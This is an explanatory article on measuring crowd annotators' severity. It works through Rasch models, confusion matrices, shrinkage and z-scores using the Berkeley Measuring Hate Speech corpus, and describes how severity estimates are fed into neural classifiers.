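# Annotator severity as an input to models trained on crowd labels

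## Crowd labels and differences in annotator strictness

Most machine-learning systems that classify text or images learn from examples that people have labelled. For a large dataset, researchers usually hire a crowd of hundreds or thousands of annotators through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each annotator labels a small part of the material. Annotators differ in how readily they give a label. One may mark a comment as hateful when another, who understood it equally well, does not. Researchers who study examinations call this tendency severity. It can be estimated for each annotator and given to a neural network along with the item, in the hope that the network will separate the properties of the item from the effect of who labelled it.

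### Individual labels and consensus labels

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, from the University of California, Berkeley, has proportions typical of crowd-labelled datasets but was made with unusual care. For *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) took about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and gave each annotator a batch of 26. Twenty were ordinary comments, and the other six came from a small reference set that the researchers had picked by hand to range from supportive to genocidal speech. The batches overlapped so that four annotators would see each ordinary comment, while each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 reviews. Annotators answered up to ten questions about a comment, mostly on five-point scales, covering such things as insult, dehumanisation and calls for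 violence. The median batch took 49 minutes and paid $7.

According to UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, the public release contains 39,565 comments, 7,912 annotators and 135,556 rows, each holding one annotator's answers about one comment. That is about 3.4 annotators per comment and 17 comments per annotator, so the average annotator saw about one comment in two thousand. Two annotators picked at random will rarely have labelled the same ordinary comment, so researchers can't compare their strictness just by comparing their answers.

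Before training, most projects merge individual labels, each given by one annotator to one item, into a single consensus label per item, by majority vote for categories or by averaging for numbers. Kennedy and colleagues note that earlier hate-speech studies generally did this, and usually discarded comments with too little annotator agreement. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, describe majority voting as common practice, but note that it goes wrong where experts are outnumbered and can hide a minority's view. A vote or an average also treats the three or four people who happened to label a comment as interchangeable with any other three or four.

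Discarding disputed comments does not solve this problem. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on every question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. A strict agreement threshold would discard much of such a corpus. Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is good. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter point out that annotators who share a bias will agree on the same mistakes. For example, two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. Kennedy and colleagues argue that annotators of very different severity should disagree about the same comment, and that what matters is whether each is consistent.

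### What severity is

An annotator's severity is how high an item must be on the scale before they give it a high label. Annotators can also give the same label for reasons other than severity. For example, one of the reference comments that Kennedy and colleagues class as hostile tells an immigrant, with obscenities, to learn the language and calls them useless. Four annotators could all answer that it is not hate speech, but for different reasons.

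Anna understands the comment and finds it nasty, but not nasty enough to flag. She flags calls for violence and lets most milder comments pass, so her answer comes from her severity. Ben meant to flag the comment, but it was his twenty-fourth and he clicked the wrong button; tomorrow he would answer differently. This kind of random error is common. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Carla reads English poorly and mistakes the comment for blunt advice. Elsewhere she flags friendly banter because it contains a swear word. Her mistakes run in both directions, which is a sign of low skill. The Berkeley survey tried to reduce one form of this error by underlining known slurs and showing which group each might target. Dev thinks the question covers only race and religion, so he passes over abuse of immigrants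 but flags a much milder remark about Muslims. He is answering a different question from the one the researchers meant.

The four answers look identical in the dataset, and only the annotators' other labels can distinguish them. Anna would rank comments in roughly the same order as everybody else, but her threshold is higher. Ben's answers scatter around that order, Carla's follow it weakly, and Dev's depart from it for a whole class of comments.

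*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical version of part of this. It models the error in a label as the sum of the item's difficulty, a stable tendency of the annotator, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Ben's slip is noise. Anna's severity and Carla's poor English both persist, so both fall under the stable tendency, and the sum alone does not distinguish them. For cases like Dev's, a variant of the framework allows the true label itself to differ between annotators.

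In Berkeley, Kennedy and colleagues checked whether each annotator's answers varied more or less than their statistical model predicted after accounting for that annotator's severity. They removed annotators who fell far outside the expected range and those who rarely noticed that a comment was about any identity group. Together, these made up 24% of the annotators. They removed annotators for severity alone only when it was extreme.

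### Which way severity points

The sign of severity is easy to get wrong. A severe annotator gives low ratings, as a severe examiner gives low marks. On a scale of hatefulness, a low rating means "less hateful", so a severe annotator flags less. Sachdeva and colleagues write that annotators with higher severity are less likely to find features of hate speech in a comment, because their threshold for hatefulness is higher. Lenient annotators give high ratings more readily.

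In everyday speech, a strict content moderator is one who removes a lot, but on a hatefulness scale that moderator is lenient. Researchers also use "severe" to describe hate speech itself, but here the word applies only to annotators. Whether an annotator appears severe or lenient also depends on how researchers number the answers. The Berkeley question about respect offers answers from "strongly disrespectful" to "strongly respectful", and the researchers coded it so that a higher number means more hateful, as it does on the other nine questions. If they had reversed the coding, an annotator who was severe on those nine would have looked lenient on this one.

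### What severity does to an average

Suppose two comments are rated for hatefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Comment P has a true value of 3 and comment Q has a true value of 3.5, which can mean that annotators of average severity split evenly between 3 and 4. By chance, P goes to lenient annotators, who add 1 to every label, and Q goes to severe annotators, who subtract 1. P's labels average 4 and Q's average 2.5, so the more hateful comment looks milder even though every annotator was attentive, skilled and perfectly consistent.

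Anyone who knew the shifts could undo them: 4 − 1 = 3 and 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. Otherwise, the remedy is to use more annotators, which is expensive. If annotators' shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one scale point, annotators are assigned to items at random, and there is no other error, then with four annotators on each item, which is close to what real datasets offer, severity alone puts P above Q about 24% of the time. With 25, this still happens about 4% of the time.

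The arithmetic has a flaw, which is that an annotator cannot add 1 to a 5. Probabilities have the same trouble, since nothing can be more than 100% likely. Statistical models of severity therefore shift the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. For a probability *p* it is

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, and 27% has a logit of −1. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so it is always possible to add or subtract more. Suppose an annotator of average severity flags a borderline comment half the time. An annotator who is one logit more severe flags it 27% of the time. For a blatant comment that the average annotator flags 95% of the time, the same extra severity lowers the rate only to 87%. Severity therefore matters most for borderline comments, which are also the ones people most want labeled reliably. The many-facet Rasch model, which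 Kennedy and colleagues used to estimate severity, places comments, questions and annotators on a single logit scale.

### What the network receives

A network that labels text first uses a language model, already trained on a large body of general text, to turn the comment into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Further layers then combine those numbers into a label. The best Berkeley networks used RoBERTa-Large as the language model, followed by a layer of 64 units. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its prediction for each example and the label in the dataset.

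If the label is a consensus label, the network trains on 4 for item P and 2.5 for item Q. Training on individual labels keeps more information. Kennedy and colleagues used one row per review, so a comment with four annotators appeared four times, with the same text but different sets of answers and severity values. They kept all the reviews of a comment on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the network wasn't tested on comments it had already seen. But if the text is the network's only input, the four rows have identical inputs, and the network can only predict some compromise between their labels. To do better, it needs some description of the annotator.

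### The confusion matrix

The older way to describe an annotator comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often each observer erred in compiling patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their model gives each observer a table, now usually called a confusion matrix. Each row stands for a true category, each column for a label, and each cell holds the probability that the observer gives that label to an item of that category. The EM algorithm estimates the tables and the true categories together.

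Passonneau and Carpenter work through a small case. There are two categories; 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators say 1 and a third says 2, so the majority vote is for 1. The two who said 1, however, often say so wrongly: they give that label to 40% and 30% of the items that belong to category 2. The third annotator is better, and says 2 for only 10% of the items in category 1. Multiplying each category's frequency by the probabilities of the three labels gives

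- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

and the probability of category 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11. The vote was probably wrong. Part of this is due to the rarity of category 1, but even if the two categories were equally common the figure would be only 0.34.

The matrix separates useless annotators from biased ones. If an annotator says "hateful" 90% of the time whatever the comment, both rows of the matrix are the same, and the labels drop out of the calculation. A biased annotator can be wrong often and still be informative, because the model knows which way the errors run. Severity is a bias of this sort. Suppose that an average annotator flags 85% of hateful comments and 10% of harmless ones. A shift of one logit either way gives:

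| Annotator | Flags a hateful comment | Flags a harmless comment |
|---|---|---|
| One logit more lenient | 94% | 23% |
| Average | 85% | 10% |
| One logit more severe | 68% | 4% |

Severity is a single number that moves both columns in the same direction. A confusion matrix lets the columns move independently, so it can describe patterns that severity cannot, such as an annotator's preference for the middle of the scale. Xu and Jurgens report that models with a full matrix typically outperform simpler ones. But a full matrix on a five-point scale requires estimating 20 quantities for each annotator, and an annotator in the Berkeley corpus labelled at most 26 comments. The matrix also treats all items in a category alike, so a borderline insult and a call for murder have the same chance of being missed if both count as hateful. A model with severity can place them at different points on the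 scale.

### Predicting annotators and labelling items

A description of the annotator might help a network predict the labels that annotator will give, and it might also help the network label the items themselves better. These two effects need separate evidence.

A model can get better at predicting annotators' labels without learning anything about the items. For example, one annotator might flag 10% of comments and another 60%, with each labelling half the data. A model given neither the text nor the annotator's identity does best by predicting "no" every time, which is correct for 65% of the labels. If the model is given the annotator's identity but not the text, it can predict "no" for the first annotator and "yes" for the second, which is correct for 75%.

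Whether a model labels items better is harder to test, because the reference label is usually a consensus of a few annotators. If the right label for item P is 3 but its lenient annotators average 4, a network that correctly outputs 3 is scored as one point too low. A fair test needs reference labels that do not depend on which annotators happened to get the item. These can come from experts or from a panel large enough for differences in severity to cancel out.

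## Estimating an annotator's severity from their labels

An annotator who flags two comments out of twenty may be severe, or may have received eighteen harmless comments. To tell which, researchers need other people's labels on some of the same comments, which show how an ordinary annotator would label them. All the methods below except the crudest use this overlap, in different ways.

### The many-facet Rasch model

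Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, modelled tests by assuming that the chance of a right answer depends on the candidate's ability minus the difficulty of the question. In the late 1980s John Linacre extended the model to examinations in which judges give the marks, by subtracting the judge's severity as well. Candidates, questions and judges are the model's "facets". Kennedy and colleagues put comments in the place of candidates and crowd annotators in the place of judges. Their equation is

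ln( *p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁ ) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

On the left, *p*ₖ is the probability that an annotator gives answer *k* to a question about a comment, and *p*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the answer one step lower. The terms on the right are all in logits:

- θ (theta) is the comment's position on the scale, here its hatefulness.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before annotators give high answers to it. In the Berkeley corpus the question about respect has a difficulty of −2.26 and the question about genocide 3.11, since many comments are disrespectful and few call for mass killing.
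- α (alpha) is the annotator's severity.
- τₖ (tau) is the extra difficulty of the step from answer *k* − 1 to answer *k*. Annotators may move easily from "disagree" to "neutral" and only rarely from "agree" to "strongly agree".

A yes-or-no question has only one step, so τ can be set to zero. Suppose θ − δ = 0.5, which means the comment lies slightly above the level the question asks about. The log-odds of a "yes" are then 0.5 − α, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(0.5 − α)).

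| Severity α | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 (average) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 (severe) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The published estimates allow the same calculation for a real comment, the obscene one telling an immigrant to learn the language. Its position is 1.18 and the difficulty of the question "does this comment contain hate speech?" is 0.86, a difference of 0.32. An annotator of severity zero would say yes 58% of the time. Anna, who finds the comment nasty but lets most such things pass, might have a severity of 1 and would say yes 34% of the time. The model predicts a "no" from her, so her "no" is weak evidence that the comment is harmless.

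With more than two answers, the equation applies to each step between adjacent answers. In an example with answers 0, 1 and 2, θ − δ is again 0.5 and the steps are τ₁ = −1 and τ₂ = 1. For an average annotator, the log-odds are 1.5 for answer 1 against 0, and −0.5 for answer 2 against 1. Since the three probabilities must add up to one, they are 0.12, 0.55 and 0.33, which gives an average answer of 1.21. For an annotator who is one logit more severe, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12, and the average answer drops to 0.79.

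Because α shifts every comment by the same amount, all annotators in this model would rank comments alike, apart from chance, and all are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, say that assuming equal consistency may be unrealistic. Their more general model multiplies the right-hand side by a slope, which is lower for annotators whose answers follow the comment's position only weakly. Carla, who reads English poorly, might have a slope of 0.5. Even with a severity of zero, she would flag a comment 73% of the time if it is two logits above the threshold and 27% of the time if it is two logits below, compared with 88% and 12% for a more skilled annotator. The simpler model will make her look severe if her batch is mostly hateful comments and lenient if it is mostly harmless ones.

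Kennedy and colleagues deliberately avoided slopes, though they discuss slopes for questions, not annotators. If slopes differ, one question can be harder than another for mild comments but easier for hateful ones, so the questions have no single order of difficulty. They kept the stricter model and removed the annotators who did not fit it. Giving each annotator a slope would keep more of those people in the data, but it would mean estimating a second number for each annotator from the same few labels.

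### Fitting the model

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values under which the labels that annotators actually gave would have been most probable. For yes-or-no questions this leads to a simple condition. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all answers, of

*y* (θ − δ − α) − ln( 1 + e^(θ − δ − α) ),

where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Setting its slope with respect to one annotator's α to zero gives

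number of times the annotator said yes = sum of the model's probabilities of a yes.

The estimate is the severity at which the model's expected number of flags equals the number the annotator gave. If there are more than two possible answers, the expected total points must equal the annotator's total points.

Suppose an annotator labels four comments for which θ − δ is −1, 0, 1 and 2. An average annotator would flag 2.4 of them on average, but this one flags only one. The expected number falls to one when α is about 1.9, so the annotator's estimated severity is 1.9. Another annotator also flags one comment out of four, but received milder comments, with θ − δ values of −3, −2, −1 and 0. Matching the expected number to one now gives a severity of about −0.1. The first annotator is therefore very severe and the second about average, even though they flagged the same share of comments.

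This example treats the comments' positions as known, but in practice the program must also estimate them, along with the difficulties and steps. It starts with rough values, solves for each set of parameters in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the values stop changing. Kennedy and colleagues used Linacre's program, Facets.

The labels alone do not determine the values of θ and α. Adding 1 to every comment's θ and every annotator's severity α leaves each difference θ − α, and therefore every probability, unchanged. The researcher has to fix the zero point with a constraint, usually that severities average zero. Question difficulties need their own constraint for the same reason, and the ten published for the Berkeley corpus add up to zero.

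An estimated severity is therefore relative to the crowd. If every annotator were lenient by some outside standard, such as a court's, the average estimated severity would still be zero, and every comment would score too high by that standard. Detecting this error would require information beyond the crowd's labels.

### Annotators who share no items

Adding the same constant to severities and positions causes more trouble when separate groups of annotators label different comments. Suppose one group labels comments 1 to 1,000 and flags 30% of them, and another labels comments 1,001 to 2,000 and flags 50%. The second group may be more lenient, or its comments may be more hateful. Adding 1 to the severity of everyone in the second group and to the position of each of its comments leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Both explanations therefore fit the labels equally well, and more labels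 within each group would not show which is right.

A researcher can still get estimates from the program by assuming, for example, that both groups have the same average severity. If the comments went to the groups at random, it is more defensible to assume that the two sets are equally hateful on average. In either case, the comparison between groups depends on the assumption, not on the labels.

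Annotators in two groups can be compared if the groups share comments or if some annotators work in both. The link can be indirect. If annotator A shares a comment with B, and B shares another with C, then A and C can be compared through B. But the comparison is imprecise if it depends on only a few labels. If the groups share one comment, and three annotators from each group give it a yes-or-no label, the standard error of the difference between the groups is at least 1.6 logits. With 500 annotators from each group, it could fall to about 0.13.

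In Berkeley, Kennedy and colleagues linked annotators through shared comments in two ways. First, they grouped the ordinary comments into sets of four, each ranging from supportive to very hateful according to a preliminary model, and put each set into four randomly chosen batches. Each annotator therefore labeled five sets, or twenty ordinary comments, and shared each set with three other people. Second, every batch included six reference comments from a much smaller collection, which had ten comments for each level of the researchers' theory. These reference comments connected people who had no ordinary comments in common. The researchers found that the annotators and comments formed a single connected network, with no two points more than six steps apart and an average distance of 3.6.

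The mixing also gave each annotator comments ranging from mild to extreme. An annotator's answers are most informative about severity on comments that could reasonably be labeled either way. Nearly everyone flags a call for genocide, so a batch of such calls would have done little to distinguish severe annotators from lenient ones.

### Shrinkage for annotators with few labels

The annotator with an estimated severity α of 1.9 labelled only four comments. The standard error of that estimate is about 1.3 logits, so the true value could easily be 0.6 or 3.2. An annotator who flagged none of the four would have no finite estimate, because raising α always makes four "no" answers more probable.

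Shrinkage pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of the crowd. It treats annotators as draws from a population, often one with a bell-shaped distribution of severities. If the population has mean zero and variance σ², and one annotator's estimate has a standard error of *s*, then approximately

shrunken severity = estimate × σ² / (σ² + *s*²).

With σ = 1 and *s* = 1.27, the multiplier is 0.38 and the estimate drops from 1.9 to 0.7. If the annotator had labelled 100 comments with the same mix and flagged a quarter of them, the standard error would be about 0.25 and the estimate would drop only to 1.8. The annotator who flagged none of the four comments now gets a finite estimate, about 1.4.

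Shrinkage makes an annotator who is extreme but has labelled little look more ordinary than they are. It still reduces the average error if the assumed population is roughly right. Learning what the population looks like takes many annotators, and Mignemi and colleagues recommend against trying it with a panel of about five. For such panels they set a separate prior for each annotator, meaning a range of plausible values chosen in advance. Shrinkage is most useful and easiest to justify in crowd datasets, which have thousands of annotators and few labels from each.

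*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* points out that models which predict labels separately for each annotator are under-determined when annotators have few labels, and that crowdsourcing makes this worse. Severity is a simpler description, with only one number per person. Kennedy and colleagues estimated it as a fixed effect, meaning a separate unknown for each annotator with no assumption about the population. This was feasible because each comment came with up to ten questions. With 26 yes-or-no answers, the standard error would be 0.39 logits at best, and ten times as many answers would reduce that to 0.12.

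That second figure is optimistic for the corpus. Annotators who saw no identity group in a comment skipped most of the questions, and the researchers expected only about 18 comments per batch to concern such a group. Answers to different questions also overlap. Those on insult and respect correlate at 0.89, so answering both about one comment provides less information than two independent answers would.

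### Severity in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Before filtering, the corpus had 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the comments and also 0.94 for the annotators. Reliability here is the share of the variation among estimates that is not estimation error:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error / variance of the estimates).

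At 0.94, the typical error in an annotator's estimated severity is about a quarter of the spread between annotators. This means that annotators differed in severity and there were enough data to tell the severe ones from the lenient ones, not that they agreed. An examination board would prefer a value near zero, which would indicate that its examiners were interchangeable.

The true reliability may be somewhat lower, since the model treats every answer as independent. Kennedy and colleagues expect a more accurate figure from a "rater bundle" model, which allows for dependence among ratings of the same text.

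The paper's example of its data layout gives an idea of the size of the correction. One comment went to annotators with severities of 0.9, −0.1, −0.5 and 1.2, an average of 0.38. Another went to annotators with severities of 0.3, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.5, an average of −0.35. The first comment's annotators were about 0.7 logits more severe on average, so a plain average of the labels would make that comment look milder by roughly that much. The model accounts for this difference when it places the two comments.

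#### Infit

An annotator's estimated severity depends only on their total. The infit mean-square, or infit, measures how well the individual answers behind that total fit the model. Each answer is compared with the value the model predicts from the annotator's severity, and the difference is squared. Infit is the sum of these squares divided by the sum the model predicts from chance alone, so its expected value is 1.

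Consider an annotator for whom the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of flagging four comments. The expected number of flags is two. For each comment the predicted square is *p*(1 − *p*), and together these add up to 0.6. Here are three ways of flagging two comments:

| Answers, from the most hateful comment to the least | Sum of squared differences | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.2 | 0.33 |
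| yes, no, yes, no | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| no, no, yes, yes | 2.6 | 4.33 |

All three annotators get the same severity. The last one flagged the mild comments and passed the hateful ones, perhaps from carelessness or misreading the scale. Four answers are too few to judge anyone by, and the pattern in the top row could easily arise by chance. Over a whole batch, though, a very low infit is also suspicious. Sachdeva and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the annotator favoured certain answer options.

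A related statistic, outfit, divides each squared difference by its own predicted value before averaging, so one very unexpected answer can dominate the result. The public release on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists both statistics for each annotator, so other researchers can apply stricter or looser limits.

Infit can be high because an annotator answers randomly or because they follow a different rule. Dev, who thought the question covered only race and religion, might apply that rule perfectly and still get a high infit, because his answers depart from the common ranking of the comments. Filtering on infit reduces noise in the scale, but it also removes some consistent annotators who see the subject differently from the majority.

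#### Who was removed

Kennedy and colleagues set the limits for infit at 0.37 and 1.9. They also required annotators to find an identity group in at least 20% of their comments, because the six reference comments, 23% of a batch, all concerned an identity group. Most annotators found a group in about 19 of their 26 comments, but another cluster found one in only about one. Annotators could skip most of the questions by ticking "none of the above", and the researchers had decided on ethical grounds to pay everyone regardless of quality. Some of the second cluster may plausibly have been saving time.

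Other filters removed surveys that people finished too quickly, surveys from suspicious internet addresses, and annotators with extreme severity estimates. An extremely severe annotator gives nearly the same low answer to everything, so their labels provide little information about the comments and their severity is hard to estimate well. Removing the extremes makes the data less useful for studying the full range of severity.

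Sachdeva and colleagues write that all the filters left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. Kennedy and colleagues had earlier reported that 8,472 annotators remained after the infit and identity-group filters alone, and 7,619 after all exclusions, including extreme severity. The public release has 7,912 annotators, which matches neither figure, so it is safer to take the counts from the released file when reusing the severities.

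The researchers fitted the model four times, removing more low-quality annotators and merging answer options that people used inconsistently along the way. They fitted it once more after the last exclusions. For the questions on violence and genocide, they reduced five answer options to two. An annotator's estimated severity in this corpus therefore depends on these choices as well as on the annotator's labels.

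### When everyone labels everything

If every annotator labels every item, severity doesn't affect comparisons between items, because each item has the same annotators and additive differences between them cancel.

In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams designed products with access to a language model at different stages, and four experts scored every proposal for creativity. The experts' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. A model with one effect per proposal and one per expert gave expert effects of −1.37, −0.24, 0.67 and 0.94 points, where a negative number means a severe expert, the reverse of the sign convention for α. Because every expert scored every proposal and the four effects add up to zero, subtracting them from the experts' scores left each team's average unchanged.

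If each team had been assigned to only one of the experts, the result would have been very different. The harshest and most generous experts were 2.31 points apart, while the study's main effect, the advantage of early over late access to the language model, was 0.36 points.

The same data show how agreement statistics can mislead. Krippendorff's alpha for the creativity score was only 0.03, because it counts differences in severity as disagreement. Yet the correlations between the experts' scores for the teams ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, so the experts roughly agreed on how the teams ranked.

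The cancellation holds only for differences that are additive on the scoring scale. Severity on a logit scale is not additive in this way, especially near the top and bottom of a short scale. The cancellation also does not equalise the experts' influence. The harshest expert's scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 and another's only 0.74, so the harshest expert had more effect on the ranking of the proposals. Finally, the overall level of the scores remains unadjusted. If proposals needed a score of 4 to pass, a panel of four severe experts would fail more of them than a more lenient panel would, even though every proposal faced the same panel.

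*LLM Judges as Raters (2026)*, an audit of language models that grade essays, makes this last point about placement decisions and pass marks, where severity can determine whether a learner gets fair treatment. Every model scored every essay, with repetitions, for more than 100,000 scores in all. This design is feasible with language models but not with a human crowd. At the median speed in Berkeley, each annotator would have needed nearly 1,600 hours to label all 50,070 comments.

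### Deviations and z-scores

Researchers who don't want to fit a Rasch model can compare an annotator with others on the same items. The simplest estimate is the mean deviation, which is the annotator's label minus the item's average label, averaged across items. A z-score also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the labels for that item. A positive result indicates leniency.

Miłkowski, Gruza and colleagues (2021), in *Personal Bias in Prediction of Emotions Elicited by Textual Opinions*, used a z-score of this kind for 7,000 Polish reviews of hotels, medical services and other subjects. People rated how strongly each text made them feel eight emotions, such as anger or joy, and also how positive and how arousing it was. The Personal Emotional Bias of annotator *u* for emotion *c* is

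PEB(*u*, *c*) = average over the texts *d* that *u* labelled of ( *v* − μ ) / σ,

where *v* is the annotator's label for text *d*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of other people's labels for that text and emotion. (For annotators in the training group, μ and σ include their own labels.) Suppose someone rates three texts 1, 0 and 2 for anger, where the averages are 2, 0.5 and 2.5 and the standard deviations 1, 0.5 and 1. The z-scores are −1, −1 and −0.5, and the bias is −0.83. Each annotator gets ten such numbers, one for each scale, so a person can be severe about anger and lenient about joy.

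The researchers computed each annotator's bias only from the 15% of texts that they used neither to train nor to test their networks. Going by the dataset's averages, that is about six texts per annotator. From how well the networks then predicted the annotators' other labels, the researchers concluded that a few texts seem to be enough to estimate the bias.

Kocoń, Kanclerz and Kazienko (2021), in *Learning personal human biases and representations for subjective tasks*, introduced a more general measure called Human Bias. Kazienko (2022) describes it as an aggregated z-score and PEB as its version for emotions. *Human-centered neural reasoning for subjective content processing* reports that values calculated with the formula correlate highly with biases learned by a neural network. This suggests that the two capture much the same tendency, though they could also share errors.

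Dividing by the standard deviation corrects part of a distortion that plain deviations suffer from. Since severity shows most on borderline comments, an annotator one logit more severe than average gets different results from different batches:

| Comment | Average annotator flags | Severe annotator flags | Mean deviation | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 50% | 27% | −0.23 | −0.46 |
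| Blatant | 95% | 87% | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Measured by mean deviation, the same person looks three times as severe on a batch of borderline comments as on a batch of blatant ones. The z-scores for the two batches are much closer together, but they give great weight to a slip on an item that almost everyone else agrees about. A single "no" to the blatant comment has a z-score of −4.4, which would dominate the average of someone who had labelled only a few comments.

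Both estimates compare labels on the same item, so they don't depend on the average level of the items an annotator received, but they can be biased by the severity of the other annotators. Someone whose comments also went to severe people will look lenient. In the Polish data, with more than 50 annotators per text, such differences almost cancel out. In *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?*, Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022) also applied z-scores to the Berkeley corpus, where a text has 3.43 annotations on average. An annotator in that corpus shares the twenty ordinary comments with only about fifteen other people, and the average severity of fifteen people chosen at random varies about a quarter as much as the severity of individuals. The Rasch model can correct for this because it also uses the labels those fifteen gave to other comments.

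The z-score is unreliable with small panels. If a panel has only two annotators and they give different labels, their z-scores are always 1 and −1, whether they differ by one point or four. If everybody agrees, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. When annotators are split into separate groups, deviations average about zero within each group, so a lenient group and a severe one look the same.

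### Label frequencies

The crudest estimate ignores the items and divides the share of an annotator's labels that fall into a category by that category's share of all labels in the pool. An annotator who flags 15% of comments in a pool where 30% of labels are flags has a ratio of 0.5. The difference in log odds is closer to the logit scale. In this example, ln(0.15/0.85) − ln(0.30/0.70) is −0.89, which suggests a severity of about 0.9.

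When batches differ, this estimate mixes an annotator's severity with the content of their batch. An annotator of average severity who receives comments half as likely as average to deserve a flag will also have a ratio of about 0.5. Non-random assignment makes the error systematic, for example when annotators choose their own tasks or when a company sends the worst material to a specialist team. In those cases, collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

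Random assignment makes the ratio right on average, but it can still be far off for one person. Annotators in the Berkeley release labelled 17 comments on average. With that many comments and a pool rate of 30%, the ratio for someone of exactly average severity has a standard deviation of about 0.37, so values of 0.65 and 1.35 would be unremarkable. In Wikipedia Detox, a set of Wikipedia discussions that Kanclerz and colleagues also used, each annotator labelled 337 texts on average, and the same calculation gives 0.08. With that many randomly assigned texts, the ratio is a reasonable rough guide to severity. In a dataset like Berkeley's it would mostly reflect luck, although deliberately mixing mild and hateful comments in each batch removes some of the variation.

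## Ways of telling a network who gave the label

The simplest way to use an estimated severity is to give it to the network along with the text, as a severity input. Other networks learn a description of each annotator during training. Target correction instead removes severity from the labels before training, so the network needs no information about annotators.

### Severity as an extra input

In the network of Kennedy and colleagues, RoBERTa-Large first turns the text into a vector *h* of 1,024 numbers. The layer of 64 units then combines this vector with α, the severity of the annotator who gave the answers. In symbols, such a layer computes

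*z* = *g*( *W h* + *v* α + *c* ),

where training sets the weights *W* and *v* and the constants *c*, and *g* is an activation function that the layer applies to each of the 64 results. The severity input needs only the 64 weights in *v*, in a network with about 355 million parameters.

Because the activation function *g* is usually nonlinear, one logit of extra severity can shift a unit by different amounts for different comments. A common activation function replaces negative values with zero, so a unit might output max(0, *s* − α), where *s* is its response to the text and α is the severity. Raising the severity from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1 for a comment with *s* = 2, but leaves it at zero for a comment with *s* = −1. The network can therefore learn that severity matters for some comments and not for others, whereas the Rasch model shifts every comment equally.

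The network predicts the annotator's answers to the ten questions from *z*. It treats a question with five ordered options as four yes-or-no questions: is the answer at least the second option, at least the third, and so on. All four use the same weighted sum of *z*, but each has its own threshold. If the four probabilities are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, the differences between neighbours give the five options probabilities of 0.12, 0.15, 0.46, 0.15 and 0.12. If a more severe annotator lowers the weighted sum by one logit, the four probabilities drop to 0.73, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.05. Training penalizes distant errors more, because a prediction one option away from the real answer gets one of the four questions wrong, while a prediction at the opposite end of the scale gets all four wrong.

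A Rasch model then turns the predicted answers into a hatefulness score. The difficulties of the questions and steps stay fixed at the values estimated from the crowd, and only the comment's position is unknown. Kennedy and colleagues drew many sets of answers at random, according to the network's probabilities, and scored all the sets together. They tried between 1 and 256 sets per comment. Using only the most probable answer to each question would lose information. If the network gives "yes" a 10% chance on the question about genocide, the most probable answer is "no", but about a tenth of the random sets contain a "yes". The most probable answers also add up to a whole number from 0 to 32, so only 33 different scores would be possible.

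The network also needs a severity for a comment that nobody has labelled. Kennedy and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendix, which value they supplied. Zero would fit best with the rest of their method, because the final Rasch step has no severity term and so treats the network as an annotator of average severity. With a value of 1, the network would predict a severe annotator's answers and the comment's score would be too low. The appendix lists a severity for each review in the test data, so the tests may have used those values, which would not exist for a new comment.

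### A learned bias for each annotator

A network can also estimate annotators' tendencies itself. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content. For each of five moral themes, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing a virtue (such as care), the opposing vice (such as harm) or neither. The researchers trained a separate network for each theme.

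BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, turns the tweet into a vector *h* of 768 numbers, and one further layer turns this into three logits, one for each possible label. The network then adds the annotator's biases:

logits for annotator *j* = *W h* + *c* + *B*ⱼ

Here *B*ⱼ is the annotator's row in a table of 23 rows and three columns. Softmax turns the result into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. If the logits for virtue, vice and neither are 1, 0 and 2 without the biases, the probabilities are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. An annotator with biases of 1, 0 and −1 changes the logits to 2, 0 and 1, which makes "virtue" the most probable label instead of "neither".

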